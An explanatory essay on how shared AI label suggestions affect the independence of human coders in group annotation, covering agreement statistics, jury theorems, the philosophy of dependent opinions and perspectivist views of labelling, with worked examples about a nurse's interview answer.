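# Independence of human judgement in group annotation with shared AI tools

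## Group annotation and what independence means in it

Group annotation means having several people each label the same material, then comparing or combining their labels. Social scientists use it to turn interviews and news articles into data they can count. Builders of machine-learning datasets use it to produce examples for training and testing models. The people who do the labelling are called coders, a term that includes annotators, raters and crowdworkers.

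Teams usually treat agreement among coders as evidence that a label is sound. That inference depends on the coders judging separately. An AI tool that shows every coder the same proposed label can produce agreement even among coders who have never spoken to each other. Whether those coders still count as independent depends on what "independent" means, and the word has at least four meanings in group annotation.

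### One excerpt and three coders

Suppose a research team interviews nurses to find out which of them trust a hospital's new scheduling software. One nurse says, "It works fine. I still keep my own list on paper, though." Three coders read the answer. Ines and Ruth label it "distrust" because of the paper list. Tom labels it "trust" because the nurse said the software works.

Teams have several people code the same short answer because a single coder can lose concentration, misread the instructions or bring a personal bias, and the team would have no way of noticing. Using several coders can also reveal that an answer allows two readings. In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (2011), Bayerl and Paul pooled the results of 96 annotation studies. They advised using five or more coders where quality is critical and three or four elsewhere, since a pair may miss readings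 that a larger group would bring up.

Tom's label is reasonable, and the team might respond by writing a rule that a precaution against the software failing counts as distrust, even if the speaker also praises the software. A codebook is a written list of codes, with their definitions and the rules for applying them.

In open coding, the early stage of much qualitative research, coders invent codes as they read, so Ines might write "backup habits" where Ruth writes "doesn't rely on it". For *CoAIcoder*, a study of software for team coding, Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023) followed the usual sequence with eight interviews of their own. Two of the researchers open-coded two transcripts separately, met to settle their differences and draft a codebook, and tested it on two more transcripts. One of them then coded the remaining four alone.

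Applying a fixed codebook is a narrower job, because the coder only chooses among existing codes. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of language-processing systems from competitions, is a typical recent case. One coder labelled all 593 systems, and a second coder independently labelled 179 of them using the same codebook. The researchers measured agreement before the two coders resolved their disagreements.

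The consensus label is the single label a group ends with. A team can get it by majority vote (two to one for "distrust" in the nurse's case), by a statistical model that gives some coders more weight than others, or by discussion. Discussion may well produce a better label than a vote would, but everyone agrees by the end, so the team has to measure agreement before the discussion starts.

### Measuring agreement

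The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the percentage of items on which two coders match. This is misleading because two people labelling at random would also match sometimes, and more often if there were few codes or one code were very common. If there are two codes and 95% of items belong to one of them, coders who label at random in those proportions will match on 90.5% of items.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

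kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, includes a small worked example in which two coders sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information.

| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
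| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total for A | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders match on 20 + 50 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Coder A uses "statement" for 30% of items and coder B for 40%, so by chance they would both use it on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. They would both use "request" by chance on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the items. Chance agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

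A second common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, defined as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Its advantages are that it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and can count small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*).

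Content analysts have long treated agreement values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff himself later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

Neither formula corrects for an influence that pushes coders toward the same answer. Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 interview answers "distrust" and 60 "trust", 25 of those labels are wrong, and two coders accept all of them. Observed agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so kappa is (1 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 1, the maximum, despite the 25 errors.

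### What Cohen and Krippendorff require of coders

Both men attached conditions to their figures. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) restates Cohen's conditions. Two raters sort items into categories that cover every case and do not overlap, and the raters "operate independently".

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for qualitative analysis, Krippendorff asks that coders not communicate about the task and that they work from identical written instructions, "and only these". He lists practices that make agreement deceptively high: picking coders who know one another well, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, letting them discuss what the instructions mean, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Artstein and Poesio found several of these practices to be common in computational linguistics, where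 projects often use long-term collaborators as coders. These coders may agree because they know what the research is for, whatever the instructions contain.

The strictness makes sense because Krippendorff wants to know whether different coders, given the same instructions and documents, would produce the same labels, which he calls replicability. If Ines, Tom and Ruth talk through the paper list and settle on "distrust", their agreement is real, but a new team that has only the codebook may not choose the same label.

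Replicability is also weaker than accuracy, which means matching a trusted standard. Most coding tasks have no such standard. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong."

### Four senses of independence

The simplest sense of independence is *no communication*, meaning that coders do not consult one another or look at one another's labels. A team can arrange this by giving coders separate files and making it a rule, and can mostly check that they followed it.

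A stricter requirement is *no common influence*, meaning that nothing apart from the item itself pushes the coders toward the same label. A hint from a supervisor would violate it, and so would an AI suggestion, which is a label or code that a model proposes and the coder sees, either as text or already filled in.

*Conditional independence* is a statistical property of coders' errors. It holds when, given the true label, one coder's label carries no further information about another's. Suppose Ines misses one in five of the answers that express distrust. If she also misses one in five of the distrust answers Ruth missed, their errors are conditionally independent. If she misses three in five of them, the two coders tend to fail on the same items, and Ruth is a poor check on Ines. This sense of independence matters most directly for how much evidence a second coder's agreement provides.

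Finally, *separate perspective* means that the coder's own background and reading shape the label. In the studies of prosodic transcription (marking the stress and intonation of speech) that Bayerl and Paul pooled, groups of experts and groups of novices each averaged 87% agreement, but mixed groups averaged only 78%. Some of the novices' labels may have been mistakes, but Bayerl and Paul suggest that others may reflect a different and equally valid way of hearing the language.

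Low agreement of that kind can make the remaining agreement more valuable. Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor with two analysts, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. The two will agree less often than a like-minded pair, but when both recommend buying the same stock, the investor has better reason to follow their advice.

If Ines and Ruth work in different cities and have never communicated, they fully meet the no-communication condition. But if each opens the nurse's answer in a tool that has already filled in "trust", glances at it and clicks "accept", they fail the other three conditions. The same suggestion has influenced both of them, and they will tend to be wrong together wherever the model is wrong. If Ines used to be a nurse and knows why people keep paper lists, her label doesn't reflect that knowledge. The effect on agreement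 can be large. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that full agreement among five coders rose from 8% of items without suggestions to 38% when a model's labels were already highlighted, though good suggestions could also explain part of such a rise.

With some tools, it is unclear whether even the no-communication condition holds. Gao and colleagues built one in which a single model learns continuously from the whole team's coding and suggests codes to each member. If Tom invents a code in the morning, Ruth may find it among her suggestions after lunch. Gao and colleagues intended this, hoping that coders would notice conflicts early and arrive at the discussion better prepared. It is hard to say whether Tom and Ruth have communicated, since they haven't spoken but Ruth has seen part of Tom's work.

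Keeping coders apart and switching off the tools doesn't guarantee conditional independence either. Banerjee and colleagues discuss doctors who look for pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, on chest X-rays. The disease comes in degrees, but each doctor has to call the film normal or abnormal. Films near the borderline are hard for everybody, so doctors who have never met will tend to err on the same ones. Because the dependence comes from the items, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that kappa and related measures are the wrong ones to use in such cases.

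Not every team wants all four kinds of independence. Gao and colleagues describe team-based qualitative analysis as a way to combine diverse perspectives into a collective interpretation, and for that purpose separate perspectives matter more than a high kappa. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns that agreement statistics risk "creating the illusion of rigor" when a team only wants its own members to be consistent.

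### The codebook and joint training are common influences too

A sceptic could object that hardly any team has ever met the no-common-influence condition. Every coder on a project reads the same codebook, and many go through the same training. If those influences are acceptable, the sceptic could argue, a shared model should be too.

Evidence supports the premise. Across the studies that Bayerl and Paul pooled, coders with training averaged 81% agreement and coders without it 70%. With intensive training the figure was 86%, but that number comes from only five studies. The comparison is also between different projects, which surely differed in other ways.

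Examples in the instructions can also make annotators' work more alike. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test items, mostly questions, after reading a few samples. In each set of samples they identified the most frequent pattern of words, such as "how long" at the start of a question. Those patterns appeared in about 61% of the items the crowdworkers then wrote. When Parmar and colleagues collected new items for two of the datasets without samples in the instructions, the patterns became much rarer, so the samples had caused at least part of the similarity. Writing a question leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label does, so the effect may not be as large in coding.

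A codebook still differs from a model that proposes a label for each item, because a codebook supplies a rule that the coder has to apply. To label the nurse's answer, Ines has to read it, decide whether a paper list is a precaution, and check the definition of "distrust", and she can go wrong in her own way at any of these steps. An AI suggestion supplies the result of all these steps, so Ines can match Ruth without having read the nurse's answer.

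A shared codebook and a shared model also lead to different kinds of mistakes. If ward policy requires some nurses to keep a paper list, every coder who follows the team's rule about precautions will code those nurses as "distrust". This shared error comes from the codebook, so anyone can read the rule and see what is wrong with it, and Ines, the former nurse, will probably complain. A model can make errors on single items for reasons that nobody has written down, and there may be no rule for a reader to dispute.

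Krippendorff's conditions draw roughly the same line. Coders are supposed to share the written instructions, because his test examines those instructions. Training is acceptable if the team can describe it well enough for others to repeat it. A suggestion beside every item violates the requirement that coders rely only on the shared instructions and training.

A model can also influence the codebook without being used to label individual segments. *Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency influencers, used a language model only to widen the list of candidate themes before human coding began. Two coders then labelled 120 interview segments with 36 themes and reached an alpha of 0.78. The model may have steered both coders away from a theme missing from the list, but it did not help decide which themes each segment showed. Training, by contrast, can affect the individual labels.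 If a team agrees on labels for forty practice excerpts and the same excerpts are in the sample used to measure agreement, the coders are partly remembering answers.

A team could also defend its use of an AI tool by treating the model as part of the instrument. It could document the model, version and prompt alongside the codebook so that another team could repeat the procedure. This seems fair as far as replicability goes. High agreement would then show that the codebook, model and coders together give repeatable labels. But a model without coders might also give repeatable labels, so the agreement would be weak evidence that three people had each read the nurse's answer and found distrust in it.

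## What another coder's agreement is worth

If Ines and Ruth both label the nurse's answer "distrust", the team has more reason to believe the label than it had from Ines alone. How much more depends on how likely Ruth was to say "distrust" if that label was wrong. Probability theory can quantify this, and the oldest relevant result is about juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern form of his theorem with two premises. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one got the answer right doesn't change the probability that another did. If both hold, the majority becomes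 more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty.

Suppose five coders label interview answers "trust" or "distrust". The two labels are equally common, each coder is right on 70% of the answers, and mistakes are as likely in one direction as in the other. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right. There are ten ways to pick exactly three coders and five ways to pick exactly four, so the probability is

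10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five mediocre coders therefore make a fairly good group, at 83.7%. Three would reach 78.4%, and twenty-five about 98%.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this doesn't necessarily make them statistically independent. Voters can still share evidence, concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot and noisy room. These common causes usually make errors occur together. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so other voters are more likely to be wrong too. The borderline chest X-rays had this effect on doctors who had never met. So 83.7% is probably too high even for coders who work without any tool.

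### Five coders and one shared model

Now suppose all five coders use the same AI tool. It is also right on 70% of the answers, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. On each answer, each coder has a 50% chance of adopting the tool's suggestion without thinking. Otherwise the coder ignores it and judges alone. Voting theorists have used models like this since the 1980s, with an "opinion leader" in place of the AI.

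Each coder is still right 70% of the time, since both the coder and the model are right at that rate. What changes is *when* the coders are right. If the model's suggestion is correct, a coder is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the suggestion is wrong, only the coders who ignore it can be right, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The majority of five is then right 97.3% of the time in the first case and 23.5% in the second, which gives

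0.7 × 0.973 + 0.3 × 0.235 = 0.752

The group has lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy, while agreement between any two coders has risen from 58% to 68.5%.

| | No suggestions | Each coder adopts half | Everyone copies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one coder | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 83.7% | 75.2% | 70% |
| Agreement between two coders | 58% | 68.5% | 100% |
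| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Effective number of coders | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Answers with a unanimous vote | 17% | 35% | 100% |
| Odds that a unanimous label is right | 69 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

A team that looked only at kappa would conclude that the tool had helped.

The last row shows the effect on unanimous labels, which teams trust most. Because the two labels are equally common, the odds on "distrust" start even. Each independent coder who chooses it multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so five of them bring the odds to about 69 to 1. When the coders adopt half the suggestions, all five are right on 31.2% of the answers and all five are wrong on 3.5%, so a unanimous vote gives odds of only about 9 to 1. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the number of unanimous mistakes rises from about 2 to about 35. A team that rechecks only the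 answers its coders disagreed on will miss all of these mistakes.

### The effective number of coders

The error correlation, r, is the degree to which coders make mistakes on the same items. The effective number of coders expresses r more intuitively, as the number of fully independent coders who would provide as much information as the actual group. The formula comes from the variance of a mean.

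Count each coder's result on an item as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and call the variance of that number σ². For two coders whose errors have correlation r, the covariance is rσ². The mean of the n results is the share of the group that got the item wrong. Its variance adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and divides by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

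With m independent coders the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If some pairs of coders are more alike than others, r is the average over all pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish and uses it to calculate that a panel of nine language models is worth about two independent votes.

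In the five-coder example, two coders' errors are linked only on answers where both adopt the suggestion, which happens a quarter of the time. On those answers both have the model's error, which has the same variance as their own errors. The correlation is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5. When the model is as accurate as the coders, the correlation r is the square of the adoption rate. Five coders who each adopt one suggestion in five have an error correlation of 0.04 and count as 4.3 independent coders. If they adopt four in five, the correlation is 0.64 and they count as 1.4.

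Hiring more coders doesn't solve this. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 4 when r is 0.25. Ten coders are then equivalent to 3.1 independent coders, and a hundred to 3.9.

The effective number describes how much the group's error rate varies from item to item, so it is only a rough guide to other things. It works well for unanimous votes. Treating the group as 2.5 independent coders gives odds of about 8 to 1 that a unanimous answer is right, close to the true 9 to 1. It works badly for majority votes in large groups. With hundreds of coders, about 85% will be right whenever the model is right and about 35% whenever it is wrong, so the majority will agree with the model on almost every answer. Majority accuracy is 74.2% with three coders, 75.2% with five and 74.8% with nine, and in larger groups it keeps falling toward the model's own 70%, even though the effective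 number keeps rising toward 4.

### If the model is better than the coders

So far the model has been no better than the people using it, which is unfair to many tools. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and everything else stays the same. Each coder's accuracy rises to 80%, and the majority's to

0.9 × 0.9734 + 0.1 × 0.2352 = 0.900

That is well above the 83.7% that the coders reached without help. A team that only wants correct labels does better with the tool whenever the model is more than about 81.5% accurate, even though the coders adopt half the suggestions blindly. This is the simplest argument for accepting convergence, and I see no error in its arithmetic.

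However, the model alone is also right 90% of the time, so the five coders have added nothing to its accuracy. The team's labels are better overall than the unassisted group's, but its unanimous votes are weaker evidence, giving odds of about 34 to 1 compared with 69 to 1 for the unassisted group.

The same people and the same model can do better if the coders never see the suggestions. If all five coders judge alone, and the model's label stands unless at least four of them disagree with it, accuracy is 92.5%, higher than either the coders or the model can reach separately. This gain exists only because the coders' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Statistical methods can choose rules like this one from the data.

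All these figures are based on the assumption that a coder either accepts a suggestion without checking it or ignores it. Real coders often check the suggestion against the answer and then accept it. Philosophers have argued for some time about what that kind of agreement is worth.

### Followers who would agree whatever the truth

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He shows that counting the other experts on each side can mislead by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a listener who already knows the guru's view learns nothing from hearing a thousand followers repeat it.

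His argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a first person, X, believes some hypothesis, and then a second person, Y, turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Goldman points out that the same is true of a partial follower. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time, or 40%, and equally often whether X is right or wrong, the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X's true beliefs than with X's false ones.

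Put the 70% accurate model in the place of X and a coder in the place of Y:

| How the coder works | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Adopts half, otherwise judges alone | 85% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Rejects one in six at random | 83% | 83% | 1 |
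| Checks, and catches half the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 |

The last two rows adapt cases from *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019), in which a student, Chad, copies exam answers from his classmate Beth. In one version, Chad double-checks what he copies and has a 50% chance of finding a mistake if there is one, so his agreement is worth something. It would be worth nothing if his checking never led him to change an answer, however careful the checking looked. In another version, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer whenever he gets a six. He is right more often than not and sometimes disagrees with Beth, but anyone who has seen Beth's answer can ignore his.

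The die matters for annotation because people easily mistake a coder's rejections for proof of checking. A coder who rejects one suggestion in six may be catching errors, or may be tired and clicking the wrong button. The team can't tell which from the rejection rate alone, so it has to find out whether the coder mostly rejected suggestions that were wrong.

The model's suggestion alone has odds of 2.3 to 1 of being right. If five coders each catch half of its mistakes, independently of one another, and all five accept a suggestion, the odds rise to 2.3 × 2⁵, or about 75 to 1. That is slightly better than a unanimous vote of unassisted coders. But if all five catch the *same* half, the other four add nothing to the first, and the odds are only about 4.7 to 1. Coders tend to catch the same obvious mistakes, so most teams' odds probably fall between those figures. Ines, the former nurse, is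 useful here because she may catch a mistake about paper lists that Tom would miss.

Goldman allows for this kind of agreement. Y can reach a belief by a route that bypasses X completely, as a second eyewitness does. The route can also run partly through X, if Y listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections X never considered, and accepts the belief only after answering them. A coder who reads the nurse's answer, looks for a reason to reject "trust" and finds none has taken the second route.

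### Coady and Lackey on dependent opinions

Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with weather forecasts in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If they repeat her predictions because her record is good, their agreement is evidence that she can be trusted. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive and applies it to climate science, where even scientists who rely on a few colleagues' work are well placed to know whom to rely on.

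A coder who accepts every suggestion can still give the team evidence about the model if she tested it first. Suppose the team thinks its model is equally likely to be 90% accurate on nurses' answers or no better than a coin toss. Ines tries it on fifty answers whose labels she already knows, intending to switch it off if it is useless. She keeps it on and accepts everything from then on. Although she no longer checks the suggestions, the team can infer from her acceptance that the model is the accurate one, which raises the odds that a suggestion is correct from 2.3:1 to 9:1.

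Coady is right about that much. But Ines has supplied evidence about the *model*, and the team had all of it on the day she decided to leave the tool on. The hundredth suggestion she accepts adds nothing more. Ruth also adds little if she tests the tool on the same fifty answers. And on many projects, whoever set up the project chose the tool, not the coders.

Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. In a 2013 paper that Barnett quotes at length, she argues that even a completely dependent opinion can carry weight of its own if the dependence is "autonomous". An autonomous follower assesses how reliable the source is, watches for evidence against it, and compares what it says with what she already believes. Lackey agrees that someone who merely repeats a source adds nothing, but she thinks this is because that person isn't forming beliefs rationally, so we don't need a special rule about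 dependence.

Barnett answers with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either one. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Everyone is rational, and the millions may never have met, but an onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely. All the people who use the strut were bound to give the same answer, so their judgements together count as one.

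From this he draws a general test: a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. The test also covers a version of the exam in which Chad first decides that Beth is reliable and then copies her without checking. An onlooker learns something from his copying only if they don't already know what he thought of Beth. Otherwise, no evidence would be lost if Chad missed the exam through illness.

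All three philosophers would count the agreement of a coder who checks each suggestion, though for different reasons. Lackey would call her autonomous, Goldman would say that she discriminates between true and false suggestions, and Barnett would say that nobody can be sure in advance that she will accept a given suggestion. They disagree about a coder who has vetted the tool but no longer checks its labels. Barnett's answer fits annotation best in that case, and the team should count her trust in the tool once rather than once for every label.

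### Common causes in jury theorems

Other work examines whether theorems like Condorcet's can hold when voters share common influences. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, accept that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. But they show that independence depends on what one holds fixed. For example, jurors might see more good in a defendant when the sun is shining. Even among trials of innocent defendants, one juror's "innocent" then makes another's more likely, because it suggests a sunny day. This correlation disappears if we consider only innocent defendants tried on sunny days. Dietrich and Spiekermann propose calling opinions independent if no correlation remains once every common cause is held fixed.

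By that standard the five coders in the example are independent, because once the true label and the model's suggestion are both known, one coder's label doesn't help predict another's. David Estlund had argued similarly in 1994 that an opinion leader need not destroy independence.

The coders can still be called independent if the model's suggestion is held fixed, but that doesn't make the group accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two premises, that voters are independent and that they are right more than half the time. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also picks out cases in which the shared influence is misleading and people are usually wrong. The coders are right 85% of the time after a good suggestion and 35% after a bad one. The second premise therefore fails after a bad suggestion, and a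 larger group is more likely to be wrong on those answers.

Checking matters so much because it can raise that 35%. Suppose coders accept every correct suggestion from the 70% accurate model and each independently catches 40% of the wrong ones. The majority of five is then right 79.5% of the time, which is worse than the same group without the tool. If each catches 60%, the figure is 90.5%. Adding coders makes the majority more likely to overrule the model's mistakes if each coder catches more than half of them, and less likely if each catches fewer than half.

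Additional checking cannot make up for what is missing from the evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors often share a body of evidence and can reach the truth only through it. Coders are in the same position. If the transcript had left out the nurse's remark about the paper list, all five coders could have read the transcript carefully, separately and without any AI, and still agreed on "trust".

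## Deciding which labels need separate judgements

The calculations so far assumed that every answer has one correct label. That assumption is doubtful for many projects, and some researchers reject it outright. How much a team loses when its coders stop judging separately depends on what the team will use the labels for.

Suppose ten coders read the nurse's remark about her paper list, each working alone and without suggestions. Six label it "distrust" and four label it "trust". The meaning of this split depends on whether the team is trying to find the right answer, record how readers differ, discover new interpretations, or apply a settled codebook to hundreds of interviews.

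### Labels with a right answer

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises reducing people's labels to a single "ground truth", but accepts it for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird or whether "learn" is a verb. A team can also settle on a single label for the nurse's remark if it regards her distrust as a fact about her that an interviewer could have established by asking her.

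In that case, either four or six of the ten coders are wrong. If each coder is right 70% of the time and they err independently, as in the earlier example, the four "trust" votes cancel four of the "distrust" votes. The remaining two give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of "distrust".

Now suppose the 70% accurate model from that example had suggested "distrust" to all ten coders, who adopt half its suggestions. Each coder would choose "distrust" with probability 0.85 if it was right and 0.65 if it was wrong. Four refusals out of ten are more than either figure would lead the team to expect, but they fit a wrong suggestion better. If the suggestion also counts as evidence, the odds on "distrust" are

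(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65)⁶ × (0.15/0.35)⁴ = 0.39

The six-to-four vote for "distrust" now favours "trust", by about 2.5 to 1. A team can't interpret its coders' vote unless it knows whether they saw a suggestion.

The best argument for Krippendorff's standard of replicability is that social scientists can rarely look up the right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) explain in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that social scientists have to infer a concept such as "security" from language. If a label depends on who read the interview, so does every finding that uses it. A team might report that night-shift nurses distrust the software more, when the real difference is that Ines coded the night shift and Tom the day shift. The labels for the nurse's remark fail this standard, because only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of coders agree.

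A team that can look up the answers for a sample of items depends less on separate judgements, because it can measure accuracy directly. Convergence is easiest to defend in this case. If the model turns out to be much more accurate than the coders, letting them follow it will improve the labels.

Even so, a lone dissenter may be worth protecting. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, point out that on complex cases most raters can be wrong and the real experts can be a minority. They also cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority on more than 89%. A patient either has the condition or doesn't, so their complaint that the majority label represented few of the radiologists well seems misplaced. The greater danger is that the dissenting radiologist was right and would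 have changed her answer after seeing a shared suggestion.

### Labels that record how people differ

Whether a comment is offensive depends on how people take it, and people differ. Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve such differences. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that the belief in a single correct interpretation is a fallacy for language in general, and that disagreement is "not noise but signal".

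Much of Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes from medical sentences. All the crowdworkers who read that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus said that the sentence expressed the relation "treats". Another sentence described how people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but the sentence does not state this. The workers disagreed about it, which showed that it was a poor example of the relation. Aroyo and Welty therefore count the workers who chose each relation. The proportions stabilized at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence.

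Plank calls plausible differences in labels "human label variation". They can come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain coder, a real dispute or several correct answers. Perspectivists differ over what to do with this variation. In what Cabitza and colleagues call weak perspectivism, a team collects many labels for an item and then reduces them to one, perhaps by a vote. In strong perspectivism, the team keeps all the labels when it trains and tests a model.

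For a perspectivist who wants to know how hospital staff would read the nurse's remark, the 60/40 split is the result. Suppose 60% of staff would say "distrust", and every coder sees the same suggestion and adopts it half the time. If the suggestion is "distrust", the measured share rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. If it is "trust", the share falls to 30%, and "trust" becomes the majority label. A better model can't solve this, because no single label can represent a divided group.

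A model could instead estimate how a group would divide. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 American crowdworkers from a particular group, such as women, had said whether they personally found it toxic. Language models and a separate set of people then estimated the percentage of the group that would say yes. For women's judgements, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

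The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer is an unbiased estimate of that share, but its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives a typical error of 49 percentage points, the square root of the variance. A model with some bias can easily have a smaller error if its estimates vary little.

Even when answers are independent, a few of them give only a rough estimate of how opinion splits. By the same arithmetic, on a comment with a 60/40 split, the average of three independent answers is typically off by 28 percentage points and the average of five by 22. Twenty workers, the upper end of Aroyo and Welty's range, would reduce the error to 11 points.

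Amin and colleagues also found that, on a second dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, a model's errors grew as the target group became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Switching on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model shifted from predicting people's answers toward applying a definition of toxicity. Amin and colleagues warn that a model with a stable but wrong estimate can reinforce a "monoculture".

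This is still a better use of a model than showing every rater the label "toxic". An estimate that 60% of women would object keeps the other 40% in the data, though it doesn't show who they are or why they disagree. But Amin and colleagues could judge the estimates only because they had at least 50 separate human answers for each comment. A team that wants to use a model for another group also needs separate human answers, at least for a sample.

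### Open coding and the reflexive objection

In open coding, the team hasn't yet decided that "trust" and "distrust" are the right categories. A coder who invents her own codes might write "trusts it but keeps a backup", and the 60/40 split would disappear because it came from asking coders to choose between two labels that didn't fit. Shared suggestions can reduce the number of distinct codes a group produces. If every coder starts from a model's "distrust", the team may never find that third reading.

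Some qualitative researchers would go further and say coders shouldn't aim for agreement at all. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke divide thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in data, into three kinds. "Coding reliability" approaches use a fixed codebook and measure agreement. "Codebook" approaches use a coding framework but don't usually measure agreement. In "reflexive" thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, the researcher codes without a framework and examines how her background and assumptions shape her reading.

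They describe a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong in which a researcher named Ho drew on his experience of hiring helpers and of working as a junior nurse. Ho asked himself how he would feel in his participants' situations, then looked for similar or contrary experiences in the data. A second coder without that history would probably have coded the data differently, and a low kappa between the two would not have shown that either was careless. Braun and Clarke call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand proof of reliable coding in such work. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, which sets out their approach, says that a second coder can help a researcher notice what she has overlooked, but that the resulting coding is different, not necessarily better. On this view, a high agreement score shows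 only that two people have learned to code alike.

A reflexive analysis may have only one coder, but it can still lose that researcher's own perspective. If Ines lets a model produce the first reading of the nurse's remark, her analysis may never draw on her years on the ward.

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a statement signed by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, rules out generative AI in every phase of reflexive analysis. The signatories argue that this analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", and they also object on grounds of social and environmental justice.

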